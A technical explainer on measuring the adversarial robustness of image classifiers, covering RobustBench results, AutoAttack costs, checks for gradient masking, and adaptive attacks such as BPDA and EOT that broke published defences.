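Testing at a single budget gives only one point on a curve, so the tester should repeat the attacks at several values of ε and plot accuracy from ε = 0, where it equals clean accuracy, until it reaches zero. The tester can count each successful attack as a success at every larger budget too, but plotting the raw results first is useful because any rise in accuracy as the budget grows reveals a weak attack.

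PGD needs a separate run for each perturbation budget ε, though a binary search for the smallest successful ε on each image can reduce the work. An attack like FAB, which minimises the size of the perturbation, can produce the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε in one run. For each ε, the tester counts the images whose smallest perturbation found is larger than ε.

*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports AutoAttack results at perturbation budgets (ε) of 1, 2, 4 and 8/255 to show how performance declines as the budget grows. The smaller budgets are especially useful for models without adversarial training. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) used FGSM and PGD as its main test because AutoAttack pushed nearly all such models below 10% accuracy, leaving little to compare. Running AutoAttack with a smaller ε would have separated the models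 without switching to a weaker attack method.

Researchers also disagree about the customary budget. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) calls 8/255 unrealistically strong, because a simple detector could recognise almost all of AutoAttack's altered images. This is a fair objection to using accuracy at 8/255 to predict how a model will perform against real attacks. But it doesn't show that adding a detector would make a model that fails at 8/255 safe, because AutoAttack's images were not designed to evade detection.

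### The best models on RobustBench

The table gives the most robust model in each of RobustBench's four max-norm and Euclidean rankings, from a July 2026 snapshot by Bunzel.

| Dataset and budget | Models listed | Best accuracy under AutoAttack | Clean accuracy of that model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 75.28% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 0.5 | 20 | 87.28% | 95.51% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 44.78% | 75.13% |
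| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 62.12% | 78.80% |

In the 2020 re-test, the best CIFAR-10 model scored 59.53% at 8/255, and the only ImageNet model at 4/255 scored 27.6%. Progress on the leaderboard has since stalled, with no entry newer than 2024. Robustness also still reduces accuracy on clean images. Bunzel found that the robust CIFAR-10 models in the 8/255 ranking were on average 7.6 points less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The gap was 8.5 points on ImageNet.

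All four leading models use a method that Sajjad Amini and colleagues introduced in *MeanSparse* (2024). It takes an adversarially trained network and suppresses small variations of its internal features around their average. On ImageNet, this raised the accuracy of the previous leader from 59.56% to 62.12%. Suppressing small variations can also flatten the gradient, so some of the gain may come from weakening the attacks, and AutoAttack's result alone cannot rule this out.

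RobustBench accepts lower robust accuracy figures from outside evaluators, including results from attacks designed for a particular defence. Its maintainers want these partly because designers may tune new defences to AutoAttack, as earlier designers tuned theirs to FGSM.

### Computing costs and cheaper tests

Most of AutoAttack's computation goes to images on which all its attacks fail, since a tester can drop an image as soon as one attack succeeds. For each of these images, the two APGD attacks together take 1,000 steps and FAB takes 900. Every step needs at least one forward pass through the network and one backward pass to get the gradient. Square Attack adds 5,000 forward passes.

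| Test | Passes per surviving image |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 2 |
| PGD, 20 steps, one start | 40 |
| PGD, 50 steps, ten restarts | 1,000 |
| AutoAttack | at least 8,800 |
| PGD, 200 steps, 180 restarts | 72,000 |

If half of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images withstand the attack, AutoAttack needs at least 44 million passes. Wong and colleagues' 30-epoch FGSM training needs about 6 million, with four passes for each of 50,000 images per epoch. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* that AutoAttack often takes longer than training the model did.

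The simplest way to reduce the compute needed is to test on fewer images. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs AutoAttack at several budgets on 1,024 images, which is enough to detect a large difference between models but not a difference of one percentage point. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead leaves out FAB and reduces the number of steps from 100 to 40. Its accuracies are about half a point higher than RobustBench's for the same models. This error is small for adversarially trained models, but FAB might be the attack that succeeds against an unfamiliar defence.

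Xie and colleagues tried to make a single attack stronger. Their loss is the highest probability of any wrong class minus the probability of the true class, and its gradient is a weighted mixture of the gradients for targeted and untargeted cross-entropy. The attack first optimizes one of these probabilities alone, then the difference. On 29 leading models from RobustBench, it outperformed the other single attacks they compared. They also used it to test ImageNet models on a million images from another source, where the models' robustness differed substantially from their robustness on ImageNet's own images. Because the loss uses probabilities, its gradient would also round to zero on a network with very large raw scores, such as a distilled one.

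A faster option is to estimate robustness without attacking the model. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) uses an index of how well a network's internal features separate the classes. Computing the index takes about a thirtieth as long as running PGD. Its ranking of CIFAR-10 models had a Kendall correlation of at least 0.81 with AutoAttack's, so the two put roughly nine in ten pairs of models in the same order. That is good enough for deciding which models to test first. However, the index produces no adversarial examples, so it sets no upper bound on robust accuracy, and the original work on it covered only convolutional networks.

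## Checking a good score for gradient masking

A model that scores well against a long PGD run may be robust, or the attack may have failed because the model's gradients were misleading. A tester can partly distinguish the two cases by running more attacks with a known expected order of strength. If an attack that should be weaker lowers accuracy more, the supposedly stronger one has missed adversarial examples.

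### Five warning signs

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner listed five contradictions of this kind and re-tested nine published defences.

The simplest warning sign is that a one-step attack such as FGSM fools more images than an iterated one such as PGD. PGD can reach every point that FGSM can, and it computes new gradients along the way, so it should fool at least as many images. If it fools fewer, it has probably got stuck at a minor peak in the loss. A tester can check for this by running both attacks on the same images with the same budget and loss, giving PGD at least 100 steps. If FGSM fools more images than PGD by more than a few, that is a warning, but it may only mean that PGD's step size is wrong, so the tester should vary that before blaming the model. A good FGSM score is not necessarily trustworthy when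 PGD fools more images. Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained networks did better against FGSM than against PGD, which fooled them on every image.

Black-box attacks should not beat white-box attacks either, because an attacker who has the parameters can also do everything an outsider can. The tester should try adversarial examples from an ordinary network and from a second network trained in the same way as the target, since Na and colleagues found the second kind much more effective. Square Attack is also useful. A black-box attack that leaves accuracy clearly below the white-box figure is a warning sign. A gap of a point or so is weaker evidence, because different attacks usually succeed on slightly different images.

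An attack with an unlimited budget should reduce accuracy to 0% unless the model gives every input the same label, because the attacker can replace a photograph of a dog with one of a ship. To check this, the tester sets ε to the full pixel range and enlarges the steps to match. If the model still classifies any image correctly, the attack has missed an obvious solution.

Random sampling should not find adversarial examples that a gradient attack has missed. Even one success suggests gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points in the ball. This takes over ten times as many passes through the network as AutoAttack needs for an image that survives it, so it makes sense to test only a hundred or so of the images on which PGD failed. Finding no adversarial examples is only weak evidence against masking, because 100,000 failures show only that misclassified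 points fill less than 0.003% of the ball (at 95% confidence). Adversarial examples can be rarer than that and still be easy to find by following a good gradient.

Finally, a larger budget should let the attack succeed more often. The tester can run PGD at 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64/255, keeping the step size proportional to the budget. If accuracy rises with the budget, the attack has missed something, and if it levels off well above zero, the attack has probably failed. On Kurakin and colleagues' undefended ImageNet network, for example, the basic iterative method gained little from a larger budget, although iterated Step-LL succeeded on almost every image.

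That network had no defence. A warning sign therefore shows that an attack is failing, but not why. If better settings or a different loss make the sign disappear, the attack was badly set up. Otherwise, the tester has good reason to suspect a problem with the model's gradients.

### When all five checks pass

Athalye and colleagues cautioned that their list of five signs might not cover every case of masking, but many designers of defences have treated it as a test to pass. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight papers that do this and gives a counterexample.

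Their counterexample is Parametric Noise Injection (PNI), a defence that adds random noise to a network's weights or layer outputs and learns during training how much to add. PNI's designers had reported that it showed none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, with and without PNI, using adversarial training at 4/255. They attacked each network using ten-step PGD with five restarts.

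The noise changes every time the network runs, so each gradient is partly random. To reduce the randomness, they also ran a version of PGD that computes 25 gradients at each step, each with fresh noise, and follows their average. If the random parts are independent, averaging 25 gradients makes the random part five times smaller. The table shows accuracy at 4/255 for the network without noise and for two of the five PNI versions.

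| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD-10 | PGD-10, averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 78.12% | 61.72% | 50.94% | not needed |
| Noise in the weights | 82.02% | 71.24% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| Noise in the layer outputs | 82.08% | 67.32% | 55.12% | 42.64% |

Under ordinary PGD, the network with noise in its weights seemed 9.7 points more robust than the one without noise. When the attack averaged gradients, it was 6.4 points less robust. All five versions of parametric noise injection (PNI) scored higher than the plain network under ordinary PGD and lower under the averaged attack. On an image transformer trained on all 1,000 classes, averaging five gradients per step was enough to reverse the result.

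Popovic and colleagues did not repeat the five checks, but their results show PGD beating FGSM, as it should. PNI probably passes because each noisy gradient still points partly in the right direction. PGD therefore makes some progress, does better than FGSM, and improves as the budget grows. The noise weakens PGD by several points without making PNI fail the checks.

The checks are still worth running because a warning sign proves that an attack has missed something, and the tester can see it without knowing how the defence works. The checks also expose coding errors. But passing them does not prove that a defence is sound. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an attack that uses averaged gradients, and concede that even this may not reveal every case of gradient masking.

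### Measuring the loss around an image

A tester can also examine the loss directly. The usual plot takes one image x and computes the loss at

x + a·r_1 + b·r_2,

where r_1 is the sign of the gradient, r_2 is a random list of +1s and −1s, and a and b vary over a grid. A grid of 21 by 21 points needs only 441 passes through the network. Near a robust model's images, the surface usually rises smoothly. A ridge close to the image, or a jagged surface, suggests that the gradient is a poor guide. But the plot shows two directions out of 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image, so a smooth plot may miss the trouble, and the tester should look at many images.

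Comparing the directions of perturbations or gradients gives a numerical check for gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between single-step and multi-step perturbations and found that it was close to zero on their masked network. Another measure is the average cosine similarity between the gradient signs at all pairs of steps in one PGD run. A low value means that the gradient keeps changing direction during the attack. Gradient alignment, the measure behind GradAlign, can serve as a further check.

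The first-order stationary condition (FOSC) measures how much progress an attack seems to have left to make. If the attack has reached the point x_k and the gradient there is g, then

FOSC = max over allowed δ of (x + δ − x_k)·g.

Under a max-norm limit, and ignoring the pixel range, the FOSC equals ε‖g‖₁ − (x_k − x)·g. Suppose an image has two pixel values, ε is 1, and the gradient is (0.5, −0.2). An attack that moves the values by (1, −1) has a FOSC of 0.7 − 0.7 = 0, so a straight-line approximation predicts no further gain. An attack that moves them by (1, 0.5) has a FOSC of 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, because it moves the second value in the wrong direction.

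A high FOSC after many steps suggests that the attack has not converged. A low FOSC is harder to interpret, because FOSC is also zero when the gradient is zero. If a distilled network's gradients round to zero, every attack on it would appear to have converged perfectly. The tester should therefore also count the zero entries in the gradient.

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Maura Pintor and colleagues, 2022) describes checks on the attack itself, including whether the gradients are usable, whether the loss was still improving when the attack stopped, and whether the attack passed through an adversarial example but returned a different point.

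### Masking after multi-step training

Masking is not limited to models trained with single-step attacks. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found it in a popular method of adversarial training whose attack takes ten steps. TRADES minimises

L(θ, x, y) + β · max over allowed δ of KL(f(x), f(x + δ)).

Here f(x) is the list of probabilities the model gives for x, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two such lists are identical and grows as they differ more. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second, weighted by β, rewards giving the same answer after an attack.

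Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 at 8/255. The two runs in the table differed only in the random seed.

| Run | Clean | PGD-10 | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

The unstable network scores higher on clean images and under PGD-10, but it is only about half as robust under AutoAttack. Square Attack, a black-box attack, did much more damage than PGD-10, which is a clear warning sign of gradient masking. Choosing a checkpoint by its PGD-10 accuracy, as Li and colleagues did, can favor checkpoints with masking, because masking raises that accuracy.

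A run counted as unstable if PGD-10 accuracy exceeded Square Attack accuracy by at least 8 points. With a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 0.1, this happened in all ten runs with β = 1, seven of ten with β = 3, and none of ten with β = 6. Smaller batches and higher learning rates made it more common. On CIFAR-10 it was rare, with one unstable run in six at β = 1 and none in 12 runs at the higher values. Not all TRADES models are therefore suspect, but a researcher who trains one with a low β on a dataset with many classes should check every run, since a good result with one seed is little evidence that the next run will be stable.

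In the unstable run, PGD-10 accuracy barely changed when the masking began, but FOSC and the agreement between gradient signs shifted sharply in that epoch. The loss surface became jagged. In some epochs the network was more accurate on attacked training images than on clean ones, much as in catastrophic overfitting. Li and colleagues trace the problem to the second term of the loss. Its gradient with respect to the weights spiked in the epoch when masking began, while the first term's gradient stayed fairly steady. They suggest that the network learned to give matching outputs at the particular points its training attack reached.

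Some runs recovered without intervention after a large update that briefly lowered clean training accuracy. Li and colleagues imitated this by adding random noise to the images in ten batches whenever FOSC passed a threshold. Average AutoAttack accuracy for the unstable seeds rose from 12.9% to 20.0%, about the same as in stable runs.

### Attack trajectories and automated checks

Such measurements can identify masking in runs that are otherwise alike, but they do not rank models by robustness. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (August 2026) recorded every step of 20-step PGD attacks on small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothes. One network had been trained on PGD examples with a budget of 0.1 and another with a budget of 0.2. Their average loss rose in nearly the same way during the attack and ended only 0.05 apart, although their accuracies at a budget of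 0.2 were 8.4% and 68.2%.

The similarity between the loss curves is unsurprising, because the study recorded them at a budget of 0.1, where the networks scored 73.0% and 75.3%.

The result for gradient directions is more useful. At the first step, the average cosine similarity between successive gradients was 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and only 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2. The study concludes that a robust model need not have well-aligned gradients. This may be right, but the study included no gradient-free attack and no model known to be masked. The low alignment could also mean that the second network's score of 68.2% under PGD is too high. Running Square Attack on that network would help decide between these explanations.

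Talluri tried to automate the whole check in AUTO-ART (April 2026). The software flags a model that shows at least two of three signs: long gradients, a gap of more than 15 points between white-box and black-box results, and gradients that change a lot when the input gets a little noise. It detected 92% of 12 set-ups known to mask gradients, but Talluri chose the threshold for gradient length to reach that rate on the same 12, so the figure does not show how well the check would work on new models.

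The gradient measure is also questionable. Talluri calls it FOSC, but the formula is the average length of the gradient and ignores where the attack has moved. A long gradient means that the loss is steep near the image, which suggests low robustness but not necessarily masking. A distilled network would pass because its gradients have almost zero length. Among ten models from RobustBench, the measure flagged only the two with the lowest robust accuracy. One was Wong and colleagues' network, which had kept most of its reported robustness under AutoAttack, so that flag looks like a false alarm. An automated check can help decide which models to examine first, but whether or not it flags a model, the result still needs to be checked by comparing actual attacks.

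### A worked audit

The figures in this example are invented. A developer says that a CIFAR-10 model is robust at 8/255. A tester runs several attacks on 1,000 images and gets these accuracies:

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clean images | 85% |
| FGSM | 84% |
| PGD-3 | 80% |
| Transfer from an ordinary network | 55% |
| PGD-50 with ten restarts | 12% |

The model's clean accuracy is 85%, so its robust accuracy can't be higher than that. FGSM lowers this upper bound by only one point, to 84%, which should already make the tester suspicious. The most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench loses 18 points under AutoAttack, and Mądry and colleagues' wide PGD-trained network lost 31 points under FGSM alone. Either this model is far more robust than both of those, or FGSM is missing most of the adversarial examples.

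PGD-3 does slightly more damage than FGSM, as expected. This is only weak evidence against gradient masking, because a three-step attack also failed to reveal the collapse of Pan's network.

The transfer attack gives the first proof that the two white-box results are unreliable. The model classified 800 images correctly under PGD-3 but only 550 under the transfer attack, so the transfer attack fooled it on at least 250 images where PGD-3 failed, even though PGD-3 had access to the model's parameters and the transfer attack did not. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 55%.

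The long PGD attack shows that at most 12 of the 55 points could be real robustness. Bender, Li and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Defense Through Diverse Directions* that high white-box accuracy combined with fair black-box accuracy indicates a mixture of masking and real improvement. The first four figures fit that description, but transfer attacks are often weak, so the 55% should not be read as the robustness left once masking is set aside.

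The last figure refutes the developer's claim. The model is wrong on at least 88% of images, either before or after a change within the budget, and no further test can raise its robust accuracy above 12%. With 1,000 images, the standard error is about one point, too small to change this conclusion. The pattern also fits the masking that single-step training produces, where gradients mislead short attacks but not long ones from random starts, though it does not prove how the developer trained the model. Running PGD-50 from a single start would show whether the extra steps or the restarts made the difference.

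The tester still cannot report 12% as the model's robust accuracy. The transfer attack may have fooled the model on some of the 120 surviving images, and AutoAttack might fool it on more. Either result would lower the figure. These further checks are unnecessary if the tester only wanted to check the developer's claim. If the model had kept 50% under the long attack, the tester would need to run all five checks on that attack before relying on the figure.

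### How two papers from 2026 argue against masking

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* introduces A3, a small module that scales down some of a network's internal signals. Its designers present three checks. PGD does more damage as the number of steps grows from 1 to 200, and as the budget grows from 2/255 to 64/255. Square Attack is weaker than each of the gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack. They did not report random sampling or an attack with an unlimited budget.

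The paper's own results give a better test, because they include the trained network with the module switched off. Each network in the table is a ResNet-18 trained with PGD on CIFAR-10 and attacked at 8/255.

| Network | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Without A3 | 47.51% | 44.28% |
| With A3 | 57.01% | 47.28% |
| Trained with A3, module off during the test | 48.87% | 46.72% |

A3 appears to add 9.5 points under PGD-100 but adds only 3.0 under AutoAttack, and 2.4 of those 3.0 points remain when the module is off. Switching the module on adds 8.1 points under PGD-100 and 0.6 under AutoAttack. So during a test, the module mainly makes PGD fail more often on images for which other attacks still find adversarial examples. Training with A3 does seem to make the network somewhat more robust, but the three checks did not show how much of the PGD result was illusory.

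The designers also point out that the gap between the networks with and without A3 stays about the same as the number of PGD steps grows. That would also happen if the module weakened PGD by a similar amount however many steps it ran. The module's formula also includes random noise. If the noise stays on during testing, PNI is a close precedent, and an attack with averaged gradients, which the paper doesn't report, would be the natural next test.

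In *Fluently Lying*, Kang and Baek (2026) attacked EMS-YOLO, an object detector that draws labelled boxes around the things in a picture. It is a spiking network, whose units send all-or-nothing pulses. At 8/255, PGD-10 reduced the detector's mean average precision (mAP, a standard accuracy score for such boxes) by 92.0%, while an adaptive version of PGD with 100 steps reduced it by only 89.4%. Kang and Baek argue that the gradients are informative, even though a stronger attack doing less damage looks like masking.

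The puzzle is partly explained by the attack's objective, which is to lower the detector's total confidence in its boxes, not its mAP. An attack can get better at lowering confidence and slightly worse at lowering mAP without any gradient masking. The number of boxes removed is closer to the attack's objective, so it is a better measure of whether the attack is working. The longer attack is much stronger on that measure, removing 89.0% of boxes against 29.0% for PGD-10.

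By the same measure, however, PGD-10 removed fewer boxes as its budget grew: 75.4% at 2/255, 72.2% at 4/255 and only 29.0% at 8/255. A larger budget should not make this goal harder to reach. The attack lowers total confidence, which the box count does not measure exactly, so this is not proof, but it suggests that ten steps were too few at 8/255 or that the gradients were hard to follow. The second is plausible in a spiking network because a pulse has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so a gradient attack has to use a smooth substitute.

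Kang and Baek offer three arguments against masking. First, adversarial examples from the other detectors had little effect on EMS-YOLO, whereas a masked model is often vulnerable to transferred examples. But the other detectors had different designs, and the paper does not report a test with a second copy of EMS-YOLO. Second, an attack they built to target the internal charge of the spiking units increased the loss of mAP from 92.0% to 94.4% on EMS-YOLO and had almost no effect on the other three spiking detectors. That difference is only about 0.013 in mAP, while the detector's clean mAP varied by up to 0.03 between runs. Third, more attack steps removed more boxes. This shows that the gradients contain some information, but the same result would occur if PGD-10 had stopped too early.

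Together these arguments make complete masking unlikely, but they don't rule out gradients that slow an attack down. A query-based attack that lowers the detector's confidence without using gradients would test this more directly. Kang and Baek leave such attacks and the full AutoAttack suite to future work.

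## Adapting the attack to the defence

When the checks raise doubts about a model's gradients, or a defence contains a step that PGD can't differentiate, the tester has to build an attack for that defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, using everything known about it and staying within the threat model. Any later change to the defence requires a new attack.

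### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient

PGD works best when the computation from image to class scores is deterministic and has a usable gradient everywhere. Athalye and colleagues describe three ways a defence can violate these conditions, and how to adapt the attack to each.

| Kind of gradient | Typical cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered | A step with no useful slope, such as rounding or JPEG compression | Use a smooth stand-in for that step on the backward pass |
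| Stochastic | Random noise, cropping or resizing at test time | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| Vanishing or exploding | A loop that processes the image many times | Change variables so that the loop drops out |

### A rounding step

A defence might round every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classification. Most small changes to a pixel don't alter its rounded value (95 and 94 both round to 96), so the slope of the rounding step is zero almost everywhere. Backpropagation multiplies the classifier's gradient by this slope, which makes the gradient at the input zero too.

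Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) runs the defence's rounding step unchanged on the forward pass. On the backward pass, it treats the step as if its output equalled its input, which gives the step a slope of 1. The attack therefore uses the classifier's gradient at the rounded image.

Take an image with two pixel values, 95 and 65, and a budget of 8 levels. The classifier sees the rounded values u_1 and u_2, and is right when u_1 − u_2 is more than 20. Let the loss be 20 − u_1 + u_2, which is negative when the classifier is right. Its slopes are −1 for u_1 and +1 for u_2, so PGD with BPDA lowers the first pixel value and raises the second. With steps of 2 levels it goes as follows:

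| Step | Pixel values | After rounding | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95, 65 | 96, 64 | −12 |
| 1 | 93, 67 | 96, 64 | −12 |
| 2 | 91, 69 | 96, 64 | −12 |
| 3 | 89, 71 | 96, 64 | −12 |
| 4 | 87, 73 | 80, 80 | 20 |

The loss stays flat for three steps and then jumps, so a tester who stopped when it seemed to have levelled off would have missed the adversarial example.

The example also shows why the forward pass must keep the real rounding step. Without it, the difference between the two values falls to 18 at step 3, and the attack stops because it appears to have succeeded. But the defence rounds 89 and 71 back to 96 and 64 and still gives the right answer. Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in for both the forward and backward passes made the attack many times weaker against one defence and useless against another.

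In a real network the borrowed gradient is only roughly right, so BPDA often needs more steps than ordinary PGD. It works well on JPEG compression, which changes an image only slightly. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests compression to protect AI agents that view web-shop pages. Accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who didn't know about the compression, and 8.3% once the test included attacks that used BPDA. The test covered only 60 pages, but the drop is too large to be due to chance.

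For some steps, treating the output as equal to the input is too rough an approximation. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that record which thresholds it exceeds. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Athalye and colleagues replaced each sudden jump from 0 to 1 with a gradual ramp on the backward pass.

### Random steps and long loops

If a defence transforms the image at random, a gradient from one draw may be useless for the next. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) attacks the average loss instead. It relies on the identity

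∇_x (average over t of L(θ, t(x), y)) = average over t of ∇_x L(θ, t(x), y),

where t is a random transformation. In practice the attacker averages over several draws at each step, as Popovic and colleagues did against injected noise.

One ImageNet defence resized each image at random and padded it with zeros. Its designers attacked it using a small fixed set of sizes and positions, and dismissed a wider attack as "computationally impossible". Accuracy under their strongest attack was 32.8%. Expectation over transformation (EOT) reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

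Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defence repeatedly processes its own output, because backpropagation multiplies the slopes of all the rounds together. Over 100 rounds, halving the gradient each time makes it about 10^30 times smaller, and doubling it each time makes it about 10^30 times larger.

An attacker can avoid differentiating through a loop in the defence by changing variables. Suppose the defence uses a loop g to move every image to the nearest one that a generative model could have produced. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where h is the generative model and z its input, and searches over z. The loop should leave these images unchanged, so g(h(z)) = h(z), and the attacker needs only the gradient through the classifier and h.

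### What remained of the 2018 defences

Athalye and colleagues tested these remedies on nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were presented as robust to white-box attacks, without a proof, and seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The table gives the accuracy of those seven under an attack suited to each.

| Defence | Designers' figure | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
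| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations such as JPEG compression | over 60% | 0% |
| Random pruning of activations | not given | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| Detector based on distances to neighbouring inputs | not given | 5% |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | not given | 55% |

The 55% for Defense-GAN should not be read as robustness. This defence uses a loop like the one described above, and Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generative model's own images. A perfect loop would have returned these images unchanged, but the actual loop altered them enough to make the attack fail. The researchers then switched to BPDA, which succeeded 45% of the time.

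The other two defences, by Mądry and Na and their colleagues, used adversarial training. The adapted attacks did not reduce their claimed accuracy.

Adding an obfuscating step can make adversarial training less effective. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a claimed accuracy of 80%, but BPDA reduced it to 30%. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which did not use the encoding, kept 47% accuracy at the same perturbation budget. The combined model had trained on examples from an attack that handled the encoding poorly, so it had not learned to resist a better one.

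### Thirteen defences in 2020

Almost no defence papers in 2017 included an adaptive attack, but by 2020 nearly all did. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and broke or substantially weakened every one. The attacks used only known techniques, so the fault lay in how the defences' designers had applied those techniques. Unless otherwise noted, the figures in the table are accuracies on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation bound of 8/255 or 0.031.

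| Defence | Problem with the original test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, adversarially trained | Followed gradients that hold only over tiny distances | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Detector that adds noise and compares scores | Used attacks whose examples had unusual scores | 71.4% detected | 0% detected |
| Generative classifier with a detector | Attacked a mixture of four terms when one mattered | not given | 0% |
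| Sparse Fourier transform, MNIST | Attacked the classifier without the transform | over 75% with 55 pixels changed | median of 14.8 pixels enough |
| New training loss | Used cross-entropy on scores about 200 apart | 24% | under 0.5% |
| Error-correcting codes | Left in logarithms that made gradients unstable | 57% | under 5% |
| Diverse ensemble, ε = 0.01 | Stopped after ten small steps | 48.4% | 0% |
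| Ensemble with low-precision members | Included no attack designed for the defence | 13.5% at ε = 0.1 | 1.5% at ε = 0.031 |
| Detector for speech recognition | Probably had a coding error in the attack | not given | all attacks undetected |
| Mixing the input with other images | Averaged failed perturbations, not gradients | about 57% | 43.9% |
| Deleting and reconstructing pixels | Did not average over the random deletions | 35% | 15% |
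| A separate detector for each class | Rewarded fooling the wrong detector | 30% | 11% |
| Detector with two opposing tests | Combined four loss terms and left the sign out of PGD | not given | 0% |

Tramèr and colleagues began each attack by reading the defence's paper and code to find reasons the original test might have failed. They then tried the simplest attack that included the whole defence, usually PGD with a suitable loss, and added complexity only when that failed. Simple attacks are easier to fix because they can fail for fewer reasons.

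Better attack settings caused most of the drop in the diverse ensemble's accuracy. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%. Increasing the number of steps to 50 lowered it further to 20%, using 250 steps lowered it to 10%, and adding three restarts lowered it to 7%. An attack that starts from a badly distorted image and moves back towards the original succeeded on the remaining images. The designers had tried many attacks, but several were close relatives of PGD and used the same poor settings.

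The noise-based detector rejects an input if random noise changes the scores too much or if the model is suspiciously confident. PGD produces overconfident examples, while attacks that minimise the perturbation produce examples that noise easily disturbs. Tramèr and colleagues therefore used a new objective. They picked a clean image from another class and altered the input until its raw scores matched that image's. Any check on the scores then operates on ordinary values. The detector still caught 10% to 17% of these examples, and averaging the objective over the noise reduced that to zero.

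An attack can also fail because raising its loss doesn't always bring it closer to success. One of the thirteen defences accepts an input only if the detector for the predicted class approves it. The designers' attack first fooled the classifier, then raised the highest detector score among the wrong classes. If the classifier now predicted "cat" and the attack raised the "truck" detector's score, the input was no closer to being accepted. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted one class at a time in both the classifier and its detector, which cut the defence's accuracy from 30% to 11%. Doubling the steps to 200 and adding restarts lowered accuracy by only about one more point, so they thought 11% was close to the defence's true accuracy under attack.

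Testing a model with and without a defence shows how much the defence adds. An adversarially trained model that mixes its input with other images kept 43.9% accuracy when Tramèr and colleagues attacked it using properly averaged gradients. The base model had 42.5% accuracy without mixing, so the defence added only 1.4 percentage points.

They also caution that BPDA is not a general way to attack non-differentiable functions. The function must already be almost differentiable, or at least have a differentiable stand-in that resembles it.

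### Fixed suites and adaptive attacks

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that people must design adaptive attacks by hand, because no automated tool can fully evaluate every defence. They argue that for any attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. This applies to both a fixed suite such as AutoAttack and an adaptive attack copied from an earlier paper.

Their results support adapting the attack to the defence. AutoAttack was tested on four of the same defences and only partly broke two that they broke completely. It left the k-winners-take-all network with 18.50% accuracy, compared with 0.16% under their attack, which averaged gradients at 20,000 random points around the image to smooth out the network's sudden jumps. AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to a model that rejects suspicious inputs. A fixed suite of attacks also becomes outdated. Talluri cites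 a newer attack that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

The arguments for fixed suites are that they make results comparable and save effort. If one team spends a month attacking its own defence and another spends an afternoon, the less thoroughly tested defence will look more robust. A suite runs the same attacks on both, and a tester can run it overnight without first studying the code. Another argument is that most designers of the thirteen defences had tried an adaptive attack and got it wrong. AutoAttack doesn't require the skill to design one, yet it lowered the reported accuracy of nearly every model in Croce and Hein's re-test.

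An attack suite is therefore a good way to rank ordinary deterministic classifiers. It is not enough for a defence with an unusual component, because the result then depends on whether the suite's attacks can get past that component. For such a defence, the tester should report the suite's result for comparison but base any robustness claim on the strongest attack found, including adaptive attacks.

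### Wrong gradients in diffusion purification

Defences that use diffusion models show how hard it can be to get an adaptive attack right. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. DiffPure, a 2022 defence, adds some noise to the incoming image, uses a diffusion model to remove it, and passes the cleaned image to an ordinary classifier. This is meant to remove the adversarial perturbation along with the noise.

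An attacker targeting DiffPure must deal with both randomness and a long loop. Backpropagation can handle the loop in principle, but storing every step's intermediate results takes a lot of memory, so DiffPure's designers estimated the gradient instead. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) recounts that they reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. Later tests improved on that estimate, but *ADBM* (2024) finds that one still used an approximate gradient, and another used exact gradients with too few attack steps or random draws.

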